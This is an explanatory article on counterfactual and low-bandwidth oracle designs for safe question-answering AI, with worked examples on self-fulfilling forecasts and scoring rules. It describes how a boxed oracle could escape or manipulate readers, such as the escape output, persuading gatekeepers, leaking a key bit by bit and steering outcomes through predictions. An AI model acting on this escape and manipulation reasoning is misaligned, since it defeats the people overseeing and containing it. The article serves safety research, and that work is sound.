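# Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles: two designs for safe question-answering AI

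## What an oracle AI is and why answers alone can be dangerous

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that can act on the world only by answering questions. Its builders keep it in a sealed environment, with no limbs, no network connection and no power to carry out its own advice. The idea belongs to AI safety, a field that studies, among other things, how people could get useful work out of a system more intelligent than themselves without having to trust it. Most writing on oracles is therefore about superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at almost everything, though a pocket calculator is also an oracle in a narrow sense.

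In 2017 and 2018 Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Xavier O'Rourke, of the Australian National University, proposed two ways of making such a system safer. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when no human sees its answer. A low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short, fixed list. Both designs are meant to address a problem that the sealed environment does not solve, which is that people still receive the answers and act on them.

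### Why people proposed it

People keep coming up with the idea of an oracle AI independently. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was already tired of hearing it. He described the usual suggestion as an AI that only answers questions and so needs no goals. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the volunteer-edited wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, credits the name to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, Armstrong and their colleague Anders Sandberg then examined the proposal at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), and Armstrong gave a shorter version of the case in a 2013 book chapter, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

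Armstrong's main reason for wanting an oracle is that people with opposed values could agree on what a safe one would do. An AI that acts by itself has to have somebody's values built into it, and libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis would each build in different ones. All of them would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, to compare how hard the two kinds of AI are to build. A full description of one group's values would be very long and the description of a safe oracle much shorter, so he thinks the safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to build. He adds that nobody needs to take the calculation literally.

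Sarma and Hay, in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), note that an oracle can influence the world only through its user, and that researchers might therefore ask it the technical questions they must settle before building more independent AI. They focus on modest, domain-specific oracles, such as a system that only does mathematics. They see a risk even there, since a larger AI system might exploit flaws in the mathematical one to manipulate the person using it.

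Yudkowsky argues that a question-answering machine needs goals, whether or not anyone calls them that. Very few of the possible replies to a hard question are correct, and to find one the machine has to choose what to look up, which methods to try and how to use its computing time. Making those choices is already a search directed at a target. He suggests people overlook this because answering "7:30" when someone asks the time does not feel like pursuing a goal, though it takes a great deal of goal-directed learning to be able to do it. LessWrong's editors extend the argument to an oracle whose goal is to have correct beliefs. It would do better with more computing power, and might do best if it converted everything outside its box into computers.

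This damages the argument from agreement more than Armstrong allows. The warring groups may well agree on the sentence "it answers questions accurately", but somebody has to turn it into a goal a machine can pursue. Yudkowsky objects that "the way the programmers meant them" does not pick out any natural category in the physical world. He thinks an oracle is possible, but only after its builder solves a large part of the general problem. Armstrong's position still holds in a weaker form, because describing good answers, though hard, is probably easier than describing a good world.

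Bostrom was less sure than Armstrong of how much safety the restriction adds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares the oracle with a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarizes the chapter in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). A genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, but each of the three types could more or less imitate the others, and people able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI as well, so the order of safety is less obvious than it first appears. Armstrong calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs in his chapter, but in their joint paper he, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude only that oracles are probably safer, according to the LessWrong entry.

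### What gets through a sealed box

Even if a box physically confines an AI, its answers can still be dangerous. Armstrong's chapter describes how a careful builder might confine one, in a Faraday cage (which blocks radio signals) filled with inert gas, surrounded by explosives and buried in a concrete bunker. He prefers crude barriers to clever ones because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced lock using a blinking light, but has no body with which to break down a wall. None of these barriers block the text on the screen, and a reader who believes it can act on it with hands, money and a network connection.

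A superintelligent oracle could cause harm through text alone. It could plausibly offer readers a great deal, including an end to hunger and disease, and so use their altruism to influence them. It could find the argument most likely to persuade a particular reader, or play one institution off against another. It could supply the design of a useful technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. Even without deceiving or manipulating anyone, an oracle might be dangerous if its advice became so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

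There is limited evidence that an AI could escape confinement through conversation alone. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five role-plays against gatekeepers who would receive $10 if they kept him in, and he talked his way out in three. Five games between people cannot show how often a machine would succeed, but three gatekeepers let him out even though they knew his whole purpose was to get past them.

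Yudkowsky thinks it would not work to give the oracle a further goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, even if we ignore persuasion. A computer that thinks moves electrons and may spin a hard drive, and these have tiny gravitational effects outside the box, which chaotic physics can amplify. If every outside effect carries an infinite penalty, the oracle incurs the penalty whatever it does, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. If only the effects that matter carry a penalty, someone still has to solve the hard problem of defining which effects matter.

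Armstrong's chapter also considers ways of catching a dishonest oracle. People could check a random sample of its answers, choosing the sample only after the oracle has answered. They could also put one question to several differently built oracles that cannot communicate, in the hope that they will not arrive at the same lie. Armstrong thought such checks were probably too uncertain to rely on. He also thought physical containment was already well understood, and that progress would come from working on the oracle's motivation. The later designs follow from this 2013 judgement, since they keep the same containment and change what the oracle stands to gain from each answer.

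### The worst case: one output that opens the box

Armstrong and O'Rourke study this worry with a very simple model. Their oracle receives a reward, which is a number that grades what it has done, and chooses whatever it expects to earn the highest reward. Each episode consists of one question, one answer and one reward, after which the oracle has nothing further to gain.

In each episode, the oracle outputs either one of the ordinary answers, o₁ to oₙ, or the escape output, e. The escape output is any message that would cause the reader to let the oracle out. It could look like a business plan or a cure for a disease rather than a plea for freedom. Once out, the oracle can control its own reward, so e earns the maximum.

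Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the question is next month's wheat price, for which the oracle's best honest forecast has an expected reward of 0.9. The escape output, e, earns 1. An oracle that maximises reward and can find e therefore picks e, even if it dislikes nobody and does not want freedom for its own sake. If the question is so easy that an honest answer is certain to earn 1, the two options tie, and the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the honest answer.

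If an escape attempt succeeds with probability p, earning a reward of 1, and earns nothing when it fails, its expected reward is p. The oracle prefers to try once p exceeds the expected reward of its best honest answer. For the wheat price, that happens when p passes 0.9. For a very hard question, where its best forecast has an expected reward of only 0.3, it happens when p passes 0.3. The oracle therefore gives up the least expected reward by trying to escape on hard questions, the ones for which people would most want an oracle. It could also answer honestly through years of tests and then stop because it had become more persuasive, even if the way it was rewarded never changed.

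Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid having to estimate p by assuming the worst case, in which the oracle's ability is unlimited. If some output would free it, the oracle knows which one and can count on it to work. Nobody knows how persuasive future systems will be, but a design that gives even a perfect persuader no reason to choose e will also work for a less persuasive one. The assumption is a safety margin and shouldn't be read as a forecast about real systems.

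The model assumes that the finished system pursues the reward its designers wrote down, but whether training produces such a system is a separate and difficult question. It also treats escape as the only danger. An answer can change what its readers do even if the oracle never escapes, as when a published prediction brings about the outcome it predicts, and the oracle may gain from that too. Finally, the model doesn't cover an owner who asks for something terrible and gets a correct answer. Bostrom raises this danger, and better incentives for the oracle do nothing to reduce it.

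The design also depends on limiting the oracle's reward to a single episode. When Armstrong announced the work in an online post, *Oracle paper*, a reader asked what would stop an oracle from answering every question with the escape message until somebody finally read it. Armstrong replied that an oracle maximising its reward for the current episode does not care what happens later. The reader asked whether this amounted to assuming that the AI would play nice. Armstrong answered that people give the oracle its reward function, so they can in theory construct one that ends with the episode, and can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training. This explains what designers can specify but not what a trained system will care about, which was arguably the reader's question.

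The harm a single answer can do depends partly on how much information it contains, which is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice, and an oracle that picks from a list of N answers conveys at most log₂ N bits. In his 2013 chapter, Armstrong imagines an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and so conveys at most about 1.6 bits per reply. An oracle that can state a probability to three decimal places has about a thousand possible replies, or roughly 10 bits. Armstrong noted that a terse oracle needs more follow-up questions. Ten yes-or-no answers convey about as much as one reply from a list of a thousand, so a short list protects people only if the oracle cannot spread a message over many replies. An oracle that gains nothing beyond its own episode has no reason to try, so a limit on bits needs to be combined with this restriction.

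### From three designs to two

An earlier draft that Armstrong put online in 2016 contained three designs rather than two: the Counterfactually Unread Agent (recognisably the counterfactual oracle), the Verified Selective Agent, and the Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent. He claimed that all three were safe as long as people followed the protocol, but found that only the first two would stay safe if the implementation was slightly off.

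The third had gone by November 2017, when the first version of the paper appeared on arXiv, an open repository for research papers. That version presents the problem as a story with two stock characters from cryptography, Alice and Eve. Alice questions her oracle while Eve listens in, and the oracle aims to pass Eve a secret key, K. Alice has to get a useful answer without letting K through. One of the two solutions is the counterfactual oracle. The other is the on-policy oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information. According to the paper, safety depends heavily on the episodes. If the oracle cares fully about later rewards, there is no safety, because it can leak K one bit at a time.

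The 2018 version keeps two designs, describes an escape output where the earlier version had a key, and calls the second design the low-bandwidth oracle. The paper's title and the spelling of O'Rourke's surname differ between the arXiv listing and the PDF, so a search for one form may miss the other.

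## How reading a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

An oracle can get a higher reward because people read its answer, even if the answer is an ordinary forecast and the oracle stays confined. A small numerical example shows how.

Suppose a city has a 20% chance of a petrol shortage next month if nobody reads a forecast. An oracle then publishes p, its forecast of the probability of a shortage. A high forecast sends drivers out to fill their tanks, which makes a shortage more likely, and a low one reassures them. Let the probability of a shortage after they read the forecast be q = 0.1 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0 then leads to a 10% chance of a shortage, 0.5 to 40%, and 1 to 70%. A rule like this, which gives the outcome (or its probability) for every prediction people might read, is called a reaction function.

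A forecast of 0.2 would have been right if nobody had read it, but publishing it raises the probability to 0.22. If the oracle then publishes 0.22, the probability becomes 0.232, and publishing that raises it to 0.2392. The revisions get smaller, and the forecasts converge on 0.25, which publication would leave unchanged because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. A prediction that is correct once people have read it and acted on it is a fixed point of the reaction function, or a self-fulfilling prediction. The forecast of 0.25 is accurate, but it also makes a shortage slightly more likely than it would have been without a forecast.

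### How social scientists met the problem

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the question to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that nobody could make accurate public forecasts of the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people bought and sold, and so change the economy it described.

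In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton named the best-known form of this effect. In his parable, the Last National Bank was financially sound in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Its depositors queued to withdraw their money and the bank failed. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people heard it. For example, a teacher who tells a student that she is about to fail an exam may frighten her into passing it. Other scholars later rediscovered or renamed Merton's idea, and according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the philosopher Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect".

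Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as a false belief. Writers on oracles use "self-fulfilling" more loosely, for any prediction that is correct after publication, even one that barely affects anybody.

When Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, buys shares in a firm, other investors copy the purchase and help push the price up. His judgement that the shares were worth more then looks correct, at least until the firm's earnings come out. An observer who sees only the price rise can't easily tell how much of it Buffett foresaw and how much he caused.

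In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon replied mathematically to Morgenstern's pessimism. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts, while Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. All three argued that a correct public prediction exists as long as the reaction function is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

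A drawing shows why this works for a single number between 0 and 1. The horizontal axis of a square is the forecast, the vertical axis is the resulting outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The reaction function is a line from the left edge to the right edge. If it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. In the petrol example, the line starts above the diagonal at 0.1, ends below it at 0.7, and crosses it at 0.25.

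The argument proves that a correct prediction exists, but there may be several. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Their reaction function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these forecasts would be correct if printed. If the AI revised its forecast repeatedly, as in the petrol example, a first guess slightly below 60% would eventually lead to 10% and one slightly above it would lead to 90%, even if the bank's finances were the same.

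If the reaction function jumps, there may be no correct prediction. For example, if an event happens if and only if the forecast is below 50%, every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

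### Why the usual reward for honesty stops working

Simon and his contemporaries asked whether a prediction can still be correct after it is made public. With an oracle, people also need to know whether its reward would lead it to report such a prediction.

The standard way to reward an honest forecaster is a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that compares a reported number, o, with the true value, F, and gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use a standard recipe for making one. Take any smooth, strictly convex function g, which is a function whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and let g′ be its slope. The score is

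S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

This formula gives the height, at the point F, of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. Let m be the expected value of F. Because the line is straight, the expected score is the line's height at m. A line that touches an upward-curving graph lies below it everywhere except where they touch. The expected score is therefore g(m) if the forecaster reports o = m and lower otherwise, so honest reporting gives the best expected score.

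The proof compares different reports o while m stays the same. If people read the report and react to it, m changes with o and the comparison no longer holds. An honest forecaster still scores g(m), but g(m) is larger for some values of m than for others, so the forecaster can gain by choosing a report that moves m.

Calculus shows how strong this pull is. When the report can't affect the outcome, a small increase in o changes the expected score at the rate (m − o)g″(o), where g″ measures how sharply the graph of g curves. This rate is positive when the report is too low, negative when it is too high, and zero when it is honest. If m depends on o, the rate gains a second term and becomes

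(m − o)g″(o) + m′(o)g′(o),

where m′(o) measures how strongly readers react. At a fixed point, the first term is zero but the second usually isn't, so the forecaster can improve its score by reporting something else.

Suppose the oracle in the petrol example minimises its squared error, the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome, where a shortage counts as 1 and no shortage as 0. Its expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², or p² − 2pq + q. Substituting q = 0.1 + 0.6p gives 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which increases as p goes from 0 to 1. The forecast that minimises expected loss is therefore 0.

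The same loss is the sum of q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the event is, and (p − q)², which measures how wrong the forecast is.

| Forecast p | Probability q after reading | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from a wrong forecast | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.1716 | 0.0004 | 0.1720 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
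| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.3000 |

The oracle predicts a 0% chance of a shortage, but one still happens 10% of the time, so the forecast isn't self-fulfilling. The error adds 0.01 to the oracle's expected squared-error loss, but making the shortage rarer and easier to predict reduces that loss by 0.0975.

Squared error leads the oracle to make a petrol shortage less likely, but a scoring rule that is normally equivalent has the opposite effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the rule made from g(o) = o² is squared error with its sign reversed, apart from an extra F². An oracle that can't influence F can ignore that term, so the two rules reward the same report. In the petrol example, though, the rule made from o² gives an expected score of 2pq − p², or 0.2p + 0.2p², which is highest at p = 1. An oracle with this reward would announce that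 a shortage was certain, and the probability of one would rise to 0.7.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and his colleagues brought this problem into machine learning as performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the thing they predict. They distinguish two kinds of solution. A performatively stable model does at least as well as any alternative on the data that appear after its own release. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data its own release would produce. In the petrol example, 0.25 is stable and 0 is optimal under squared error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it learning when a predictor lowers its error under current conditions, and steering when it lowers its error by changing those conditions.

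### How much honesty a better score can recover

One question is whether a better scoring rule could close the gap between stable and optimal predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues study an expert, either a person or an AI, that knows the reaction function and chooses the report with the best expected score. The person asking knows only a limit on how steep the function can be.

No proper scoring rule solves the problem completely. The paper shows that for every strictly proper rule, there is a reaction function with a single fixed point that the expert would do better not to report. This can happen even when a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome. The paper also shows that if a reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, setting aside reports that give some outcome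 a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The formula above explains this for two outcomes, because its second term is zero at a fixed point only if readers happen not to react there or the slope of g happens to be zero.

With two outcomes, it is possible to make the error as small as people like. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

o − m(o) = m′(o)g′(o)/g″(o),

so the score should use a function whose slope is small compared with its curvature. An exponential function does this everywhere. If g′(o) = e^(Ko), the ratio of slope to curvature is always 1/K, and the error is at most the steepness of the reaction function divided by K. In the petrol example, K = 60 leads the oracle to report 0.275, after which the probability of a shortage is 0.265. The forecast is wrong by one percentage point rather than ten.

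The rule achieves this accuracy by penalising errors very unevenly. With K = 60, the penalty for a given misreport is about ten trillion times larger when the true probability is 0.75 than when it is 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. They prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as people demand smaller errors. The rule also still scores some fixed points higher than others. Among several honest forecasts, the highest or the lowest always scores best, and in the bank-run example the exponential rule would give the best score to the forecast near 90%.

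With three or more outcomes, even the impractical solution does not work. For a given limit on how strongly readers react, there is provably some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When reactions are weak, this error is at least proportional to their strength.

The reason is roughly geometric. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down a line, and an exponential score can penalize movement in both directions at every point. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and a forecast can also move sideways, along a curve on which every honest forecast earns the same score. To penalize small sideways errors, each of these curves must bend sharply. A curve that bends sharply along its whole length soon closes into a small loop, and small loops can't fill the triangle.

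Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to see how large the errors might be. With two outcomes, squared-error scoring and straight-line reaction functions, the worst error matched their theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. Measured on a single probability, that error is half the slope. For example, if changing a forecast by 4 percentage points changes the outcome's probability by 1 point, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by 12.5 points. At steeper slopes, the worst error shrinks, partly because a forecast can't go below 0 or above 1.

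One simulation with five possible outcomes used 1,000 random reaction functions and kept the 948 whose calculations finished within two minutes. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The distance was more than 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The strength of readers' reactions explained only some of the variation in distance, and the position of the fixed point mattered more. These are toy models with random linear reactions, so the figures don't estimate how wrong a real oracle would be, but they do show that large errors can occur without an unusual reaction function.

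Changing the procedure seems more promising than changing the score. The system treats the outcome's current probability as fixed while it improves its forecast, then observes the new probability and repeats. Under suitable conditions, its forecasts settle at a fixed point, as the revisions in the petrol example did. The system has no incentive to reach one fixed point rather than another, and the one it reaches depends on its starting forecast. This does not establish whether ordinary training works the same way.

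### Why an accurate prediction can still be a bad one

An oracle that reports only self-confirming predictions (fixed points) may still be dangerous. Armstrong argues that such predictions can be arbitrarily bad, and gives the example of a perverse donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give as much as £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict the amount. He then tears up the cheque and writes another for £1 less than the prediction, or for £0 if the prediction is £0. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. If he instead writes a cheque for £1 more than the prediction, up to his maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

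The donor's original intention has no effect on either answer. The size of his perversity doesn't matter either, since adding or subtracting a penny would give the same extremes. If he could also fine the charity, or give more than £2,000,000, the accurate predictions would move to the new limits. Allowing the charity to be approximately right doesn't help in general, because someone can adjust the example so that the approximate answers are also far from the original cheque.

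The example works because the donor's reaction rises at the same rate as the prediction. In the petrol example, the fixed point is 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25, which is fairly close to the original probability. If the slope were 0.99 instead of 0.6, a constant of 0.001 would put the fixed point at 0.1, and a constant of 0.009 would put it at 0.9. So when people follow forecasts almost completely, tiny differences in how they react can greatly change which predictions are accurate.

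Armstrong accepts that few donors behave like this, and that real donations usually depend on settled plans and limited budgets. Self-fulfilling predictions tend to arise where the outcome was already finely balanced, as in politics. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose a company that makes a profit of £100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's figure. If the AI answers zero, the owner may conclude that the business is doomed and close it, so the profit is zero. If it answers £10 million, the owner may put all the company's money into the one project that could possibly earn that much. In a stranger example, the AI predicts £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits spell SUPERINT when each group stands for a letter of the alphabet. The owner takes this as a suggestion to build a superintelligence, which delivers exactly that profit.

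Armstrong agrees that many simple predictors would be unlikely to find such an answer in practice. For example, a program that has only ever produced ordinary stock-market forecasts, and has no detailed model of its readers, is unlikely to stumble on a number that contains a hidden instruction. He worries instead that a predictor could gradually learn which ordinary forecasts tend to confirm themselves, then build on that skill to influence people more effectively. Whether training would lead to this remains an open empirical question. The donor example does show that a prediction's accuracy after publication isn't, by itself, evidence that the outcome is good.

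Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learning algorithm can always find accurate predictions efficiently, even when the reaction function jumps, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. In the earlier case where an event happens only if the forecast is below 50%, the algorithm could choose at random between 49% and 51%. The event would then happen half the time, and the forecasts would be right on average.

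Perdomo also showed that such predictions can be useless. If an event always happens with exactly the probability somebody announces, a forecast of 50% is perfectly accurate and no amount of data could refute it, yet it has the highest expected squared error of any announced forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would have no error. Perdomo concludes that forecasters should think about steering outcomes, and about which outcomes the score should favour. An oracle designer would draw a more cautious lesson, because a powerful system that could avoid any error by forecasting either 0% or 100% would be free to decide whether the event happens.

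### Influence, incentive and manipulation

These examples involve three different things that are easily confused. One is influence, which an oracle has whenever its readers would have acted differently without its answer. A spreadsheet can have influence in this sense. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that there is nothing wrong with influence, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers.

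An oracle has an incentive to use that influence only if it can increase its reward by changing the outcome. The petrol forecaster that announces 0 has this incentive. The one that revises its forecast until it reaches 0.25 influences drivers just as much, but it treats the probability as given at each step and gains nothing from changing it. The incentive can therefore be removed even if people still act on the forecast.

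To manipulate people, an oracle has to choose an answer because of what it will make them do, which requires some model of how they will react. A system could have the incentive to manipulate without the ability, like Armstrong's simple stock-market predictor. Harm can also occur without manipulation. If a revising forecaster happens to begin at 61% in the bank-run example, it ends by publishing an accurate forecast of 90%, and a bank probably fails, although the system did not choose its forecast to cause the failure.

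A scoring rule can't easily fix this last case, because both 10% and 90% are honest answers. Heitzig thinks the danger lies in this freedom to choose. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, when announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct. Any rule for picking one of them would affect her company's chances on grounds she didn't specify, and a capable system might learn to manipulate the rule. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is instead rewarded based on a world in which nobody reads its answer, so people's reactions to the answer don't affect its score.

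## The counterfactual oracle, rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

If people switch an oracle off before they look at its answer, it cannot gain from their reactions. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that doing this every time would be safe but useless. The oracle would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but also no reason to be right, since nobody would reward accuracy. The counterfactual oracle is also switched off early, but there is a small random chance of an erasure, in which its answer goes to an automatic judge and no human ever sees it. The oracle can earn a reward only when an erasure happens.

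### One episode from start to finish

In the petrol forecast example, city officials ask for the probability of a shortage next month, which is 20% if nobody reads a forecast. They have set the erasure rate at one in ten. The oracle outputs a number, and a random draw that it can't foresee or influence decides whether the number is erased before anyone reads it.

Nine times out of ten, the officials record a reward of 0 and switch the oracle off before they read its answer. Its episode is then over, so nothing they do after reading can earn it any reward, even if they release it.

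One time in ten, the number goes to the judge instead. The judge stores it, waits for the month to pass and looks up whether there was a shortage, using a source the officials chose in advance. It then rewards the oracle according to how close the number was to the outcome. The officials never see that answer, even after the month has ended.

The escape output, which earned the maximum reward in the simple model, is now a poor choice. If people read it, they may well open the box, but the reward is already fixed at 0. If an erasure happens, the judge scores the message as a forecast, and a message designed to persuade a person is unlikely to score well.

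### Why the best answer ignores its own effect

Let I_E equal 1 when an erasure, E, happens and 0 when it doesn't. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E S(F, o),

where F is the quantity people ask about, o is the oracle's answer and S is the proper scoring rule made from a convex function g. If an erasure happens with probability ε, the expected reward for answering o is

ε × (the expected value of S(F, o) given E) + (1 − ε) × 0.

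The second part is zero whatever the oracle answers. In the first part, nobody has read o, so o can't change F. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), where E(…) stands for an expected value and a bare E for the erasure. Call this number m. Putting in the formula for S, the expected reward becomes

ε[g(o) + (m − o)g′(o)].

The expression in brackets is the one that rewards honesty when a forecast can't affect the outcome, and it is highest when o = m. Multiplying by ε shrinks the expected reward of every answer in the same proportion, so the best answer remains the best. The oracle therefore does best by reporting

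o = E(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. When people did read the report, the extra term m′(o)g′(o) pulled the forecaster away from honesty. That term is now zero because m no longer changes with o.

In the petrol example, E(F | E) is 0.20. The table compares the expected squared error of several forecasts when drivers read them and after an erasure.

| Forecast | Expected squared error if drivers read it | Expected squared error after an erasure |
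|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.2000 |
| 0.20 | 0.1720 | 0.1600 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1625 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.3000 | 0.8000 |

An oracle scored on the middle column still announces 0, while one scored on the right-hand column announces 0.20. The score made from o², which earlier led the oracle to announce that a shortage was certain, now also leads it to announce 0.20. Once drivers read that forecast, the probability of a shortage rises to 0.22. The published forecast is therefore two percentage points too low, but this error doesn't affect the oracle's reward.

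The design also removes the choice between several self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct after publication, but a run has only one probability if nobody reads a forecast. For Armstrong's perverse donor, the only prediction that would be accurate after he read it was £0. If he never sees a prediction, he presumably hands over the original cheque, so a counterfactual oracle would predict £1,000,000. If he then read that prediction, he would write a cheque for £999,999 instead.

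### What the proof takes for granted

The erasure has to be independent of whatever affects the outcome. Suppose that, instead of using a random draw, the officials left the answer to the judge whenever they were too busy to read it. They are probably busiest when fuel is already scarce, so E(F | E) would be the probability of a shortage in a bad month, which is too high for an ordinary one. With a random draw, the erased months differ from the others only in that nobody reads the forecast.

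The oracle must also have no influence over the draw, because it can expect a higher reward in one branch than in the other. If its reward is the negative squared error, an erased answer earns at most 0 and usually less, while an answer that people read earns exactly 0, so the oracle does better when people read its answer. With the score made from o², an honest answer has an expected score of m² after an erasure, which is usually positive, so the oracle does better when nobody reads its answer. Either incentive could distort the answers if, for example, officials were more likely to discard dull ones. An oracle that could tell in advance that people would read its answer would have no incentive at all, since every answer would earn 0.

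The judge has to be automatic, because a human judge would be another reader the oracle could manipulate, and it has to be secure. In the online discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a critic asks how anyone could build a judge that is secure against a superintelligence, and adds that people couldn't check for tampering because they aren't allowed to look at erased answers. Another online post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, proposes a partial solution, a judge that only measures the distance between the oracle's output and an independently recorded result. In the comments, Alex Turner objects that this judge is still a physical system, so making it hard to hack raises the same difficulties as building a secure box.

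The design still needs a strong box, but when the oracle can earn a reward, its answer goes to an automated judge, which is a much smaller target for manipulation than a human reader. A program that subtracts one number from another has no hopes or fears to exploit. This advantage would shrink if the judge had to interpret long texts.

The question must also have an outcome that the judge can use to score an unread answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answers that people read will be informative only if doctors also test the treatment when an answer is erased. If a hospital runs trials only for treatments the oracle has recommended, no trial follows an erased answer, and the judge has nothing to compare it with. Somebody therefore has to commit to the trial in advance. It is also harder to ask this oracle for advice than for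 a forecast, because nobody can follow advice they haven't seen.

Finally, people must accept that they won't get an answer to an erased question. If they asked a second oracle the same question, the first one would be forecasting a world in which they read the second one's answer.

### The cost of erasing rarely

In the derivation, the oracle's best answer is the same whether the erasure probability ε is one in ten or one in a million. Officials would prefer a low ε, because each erasure deprives them of an answer they wanted, perhaps urgently. But the proof assumes an oracle that already knows how to maximise its reward. A system that has to learn gets feedback only from erased episodes, so a lower ε gives it less to learn from.

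To collect 1,000 scored answers, officials would have to ask about 10,000 questions at an erasure rate of 10%, and about 100,000 at 1%. The system also can't be scored until the outcome is known, so it would have to wait ten years to learn from a question about the next ten years. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe such training as expensive and slow, and note that it gives up opportunities to learn useful information. For example, officials find out what happened in the months when people read the forecast, but the system can't safely train on those outcomes because its own answers may have influenced them.

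The zero reward can cause trouble in training. Under reversed squared error, 0 is the best possible score, so a learner that counted the episodes people read would get a perfect score for almost every answer. Good answers would still score higher on average, because erasures are equally likely for good and bad answers, but the advantage would be tiny. In the petrol example, a forecast of 0.20 beats a forecast of 0 by 0.04 after an erasure, but by only 0.0004 on average over all episodes if the erasure rate is 1%.

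In the discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant worries that these uninformative zeros could stop the oracle from learning anything, and reports that Armstrong expected them to have no effect or merely slow its learning. Another suggests skipping the update in those episodes, and the first agrees that this would solve the problem. Skipping updates doesn't create more data, though.

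The same discussion considers whether an untrained oracle, trying answers at random, might produce an escape message by accident, which people would then read with probability 1 − ε. A reply puts the chance of this at close to zero, since nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards such a message. That seems right for a system choosing among random strings, but it is less reassuring for one that already has a good command of language when training begins.

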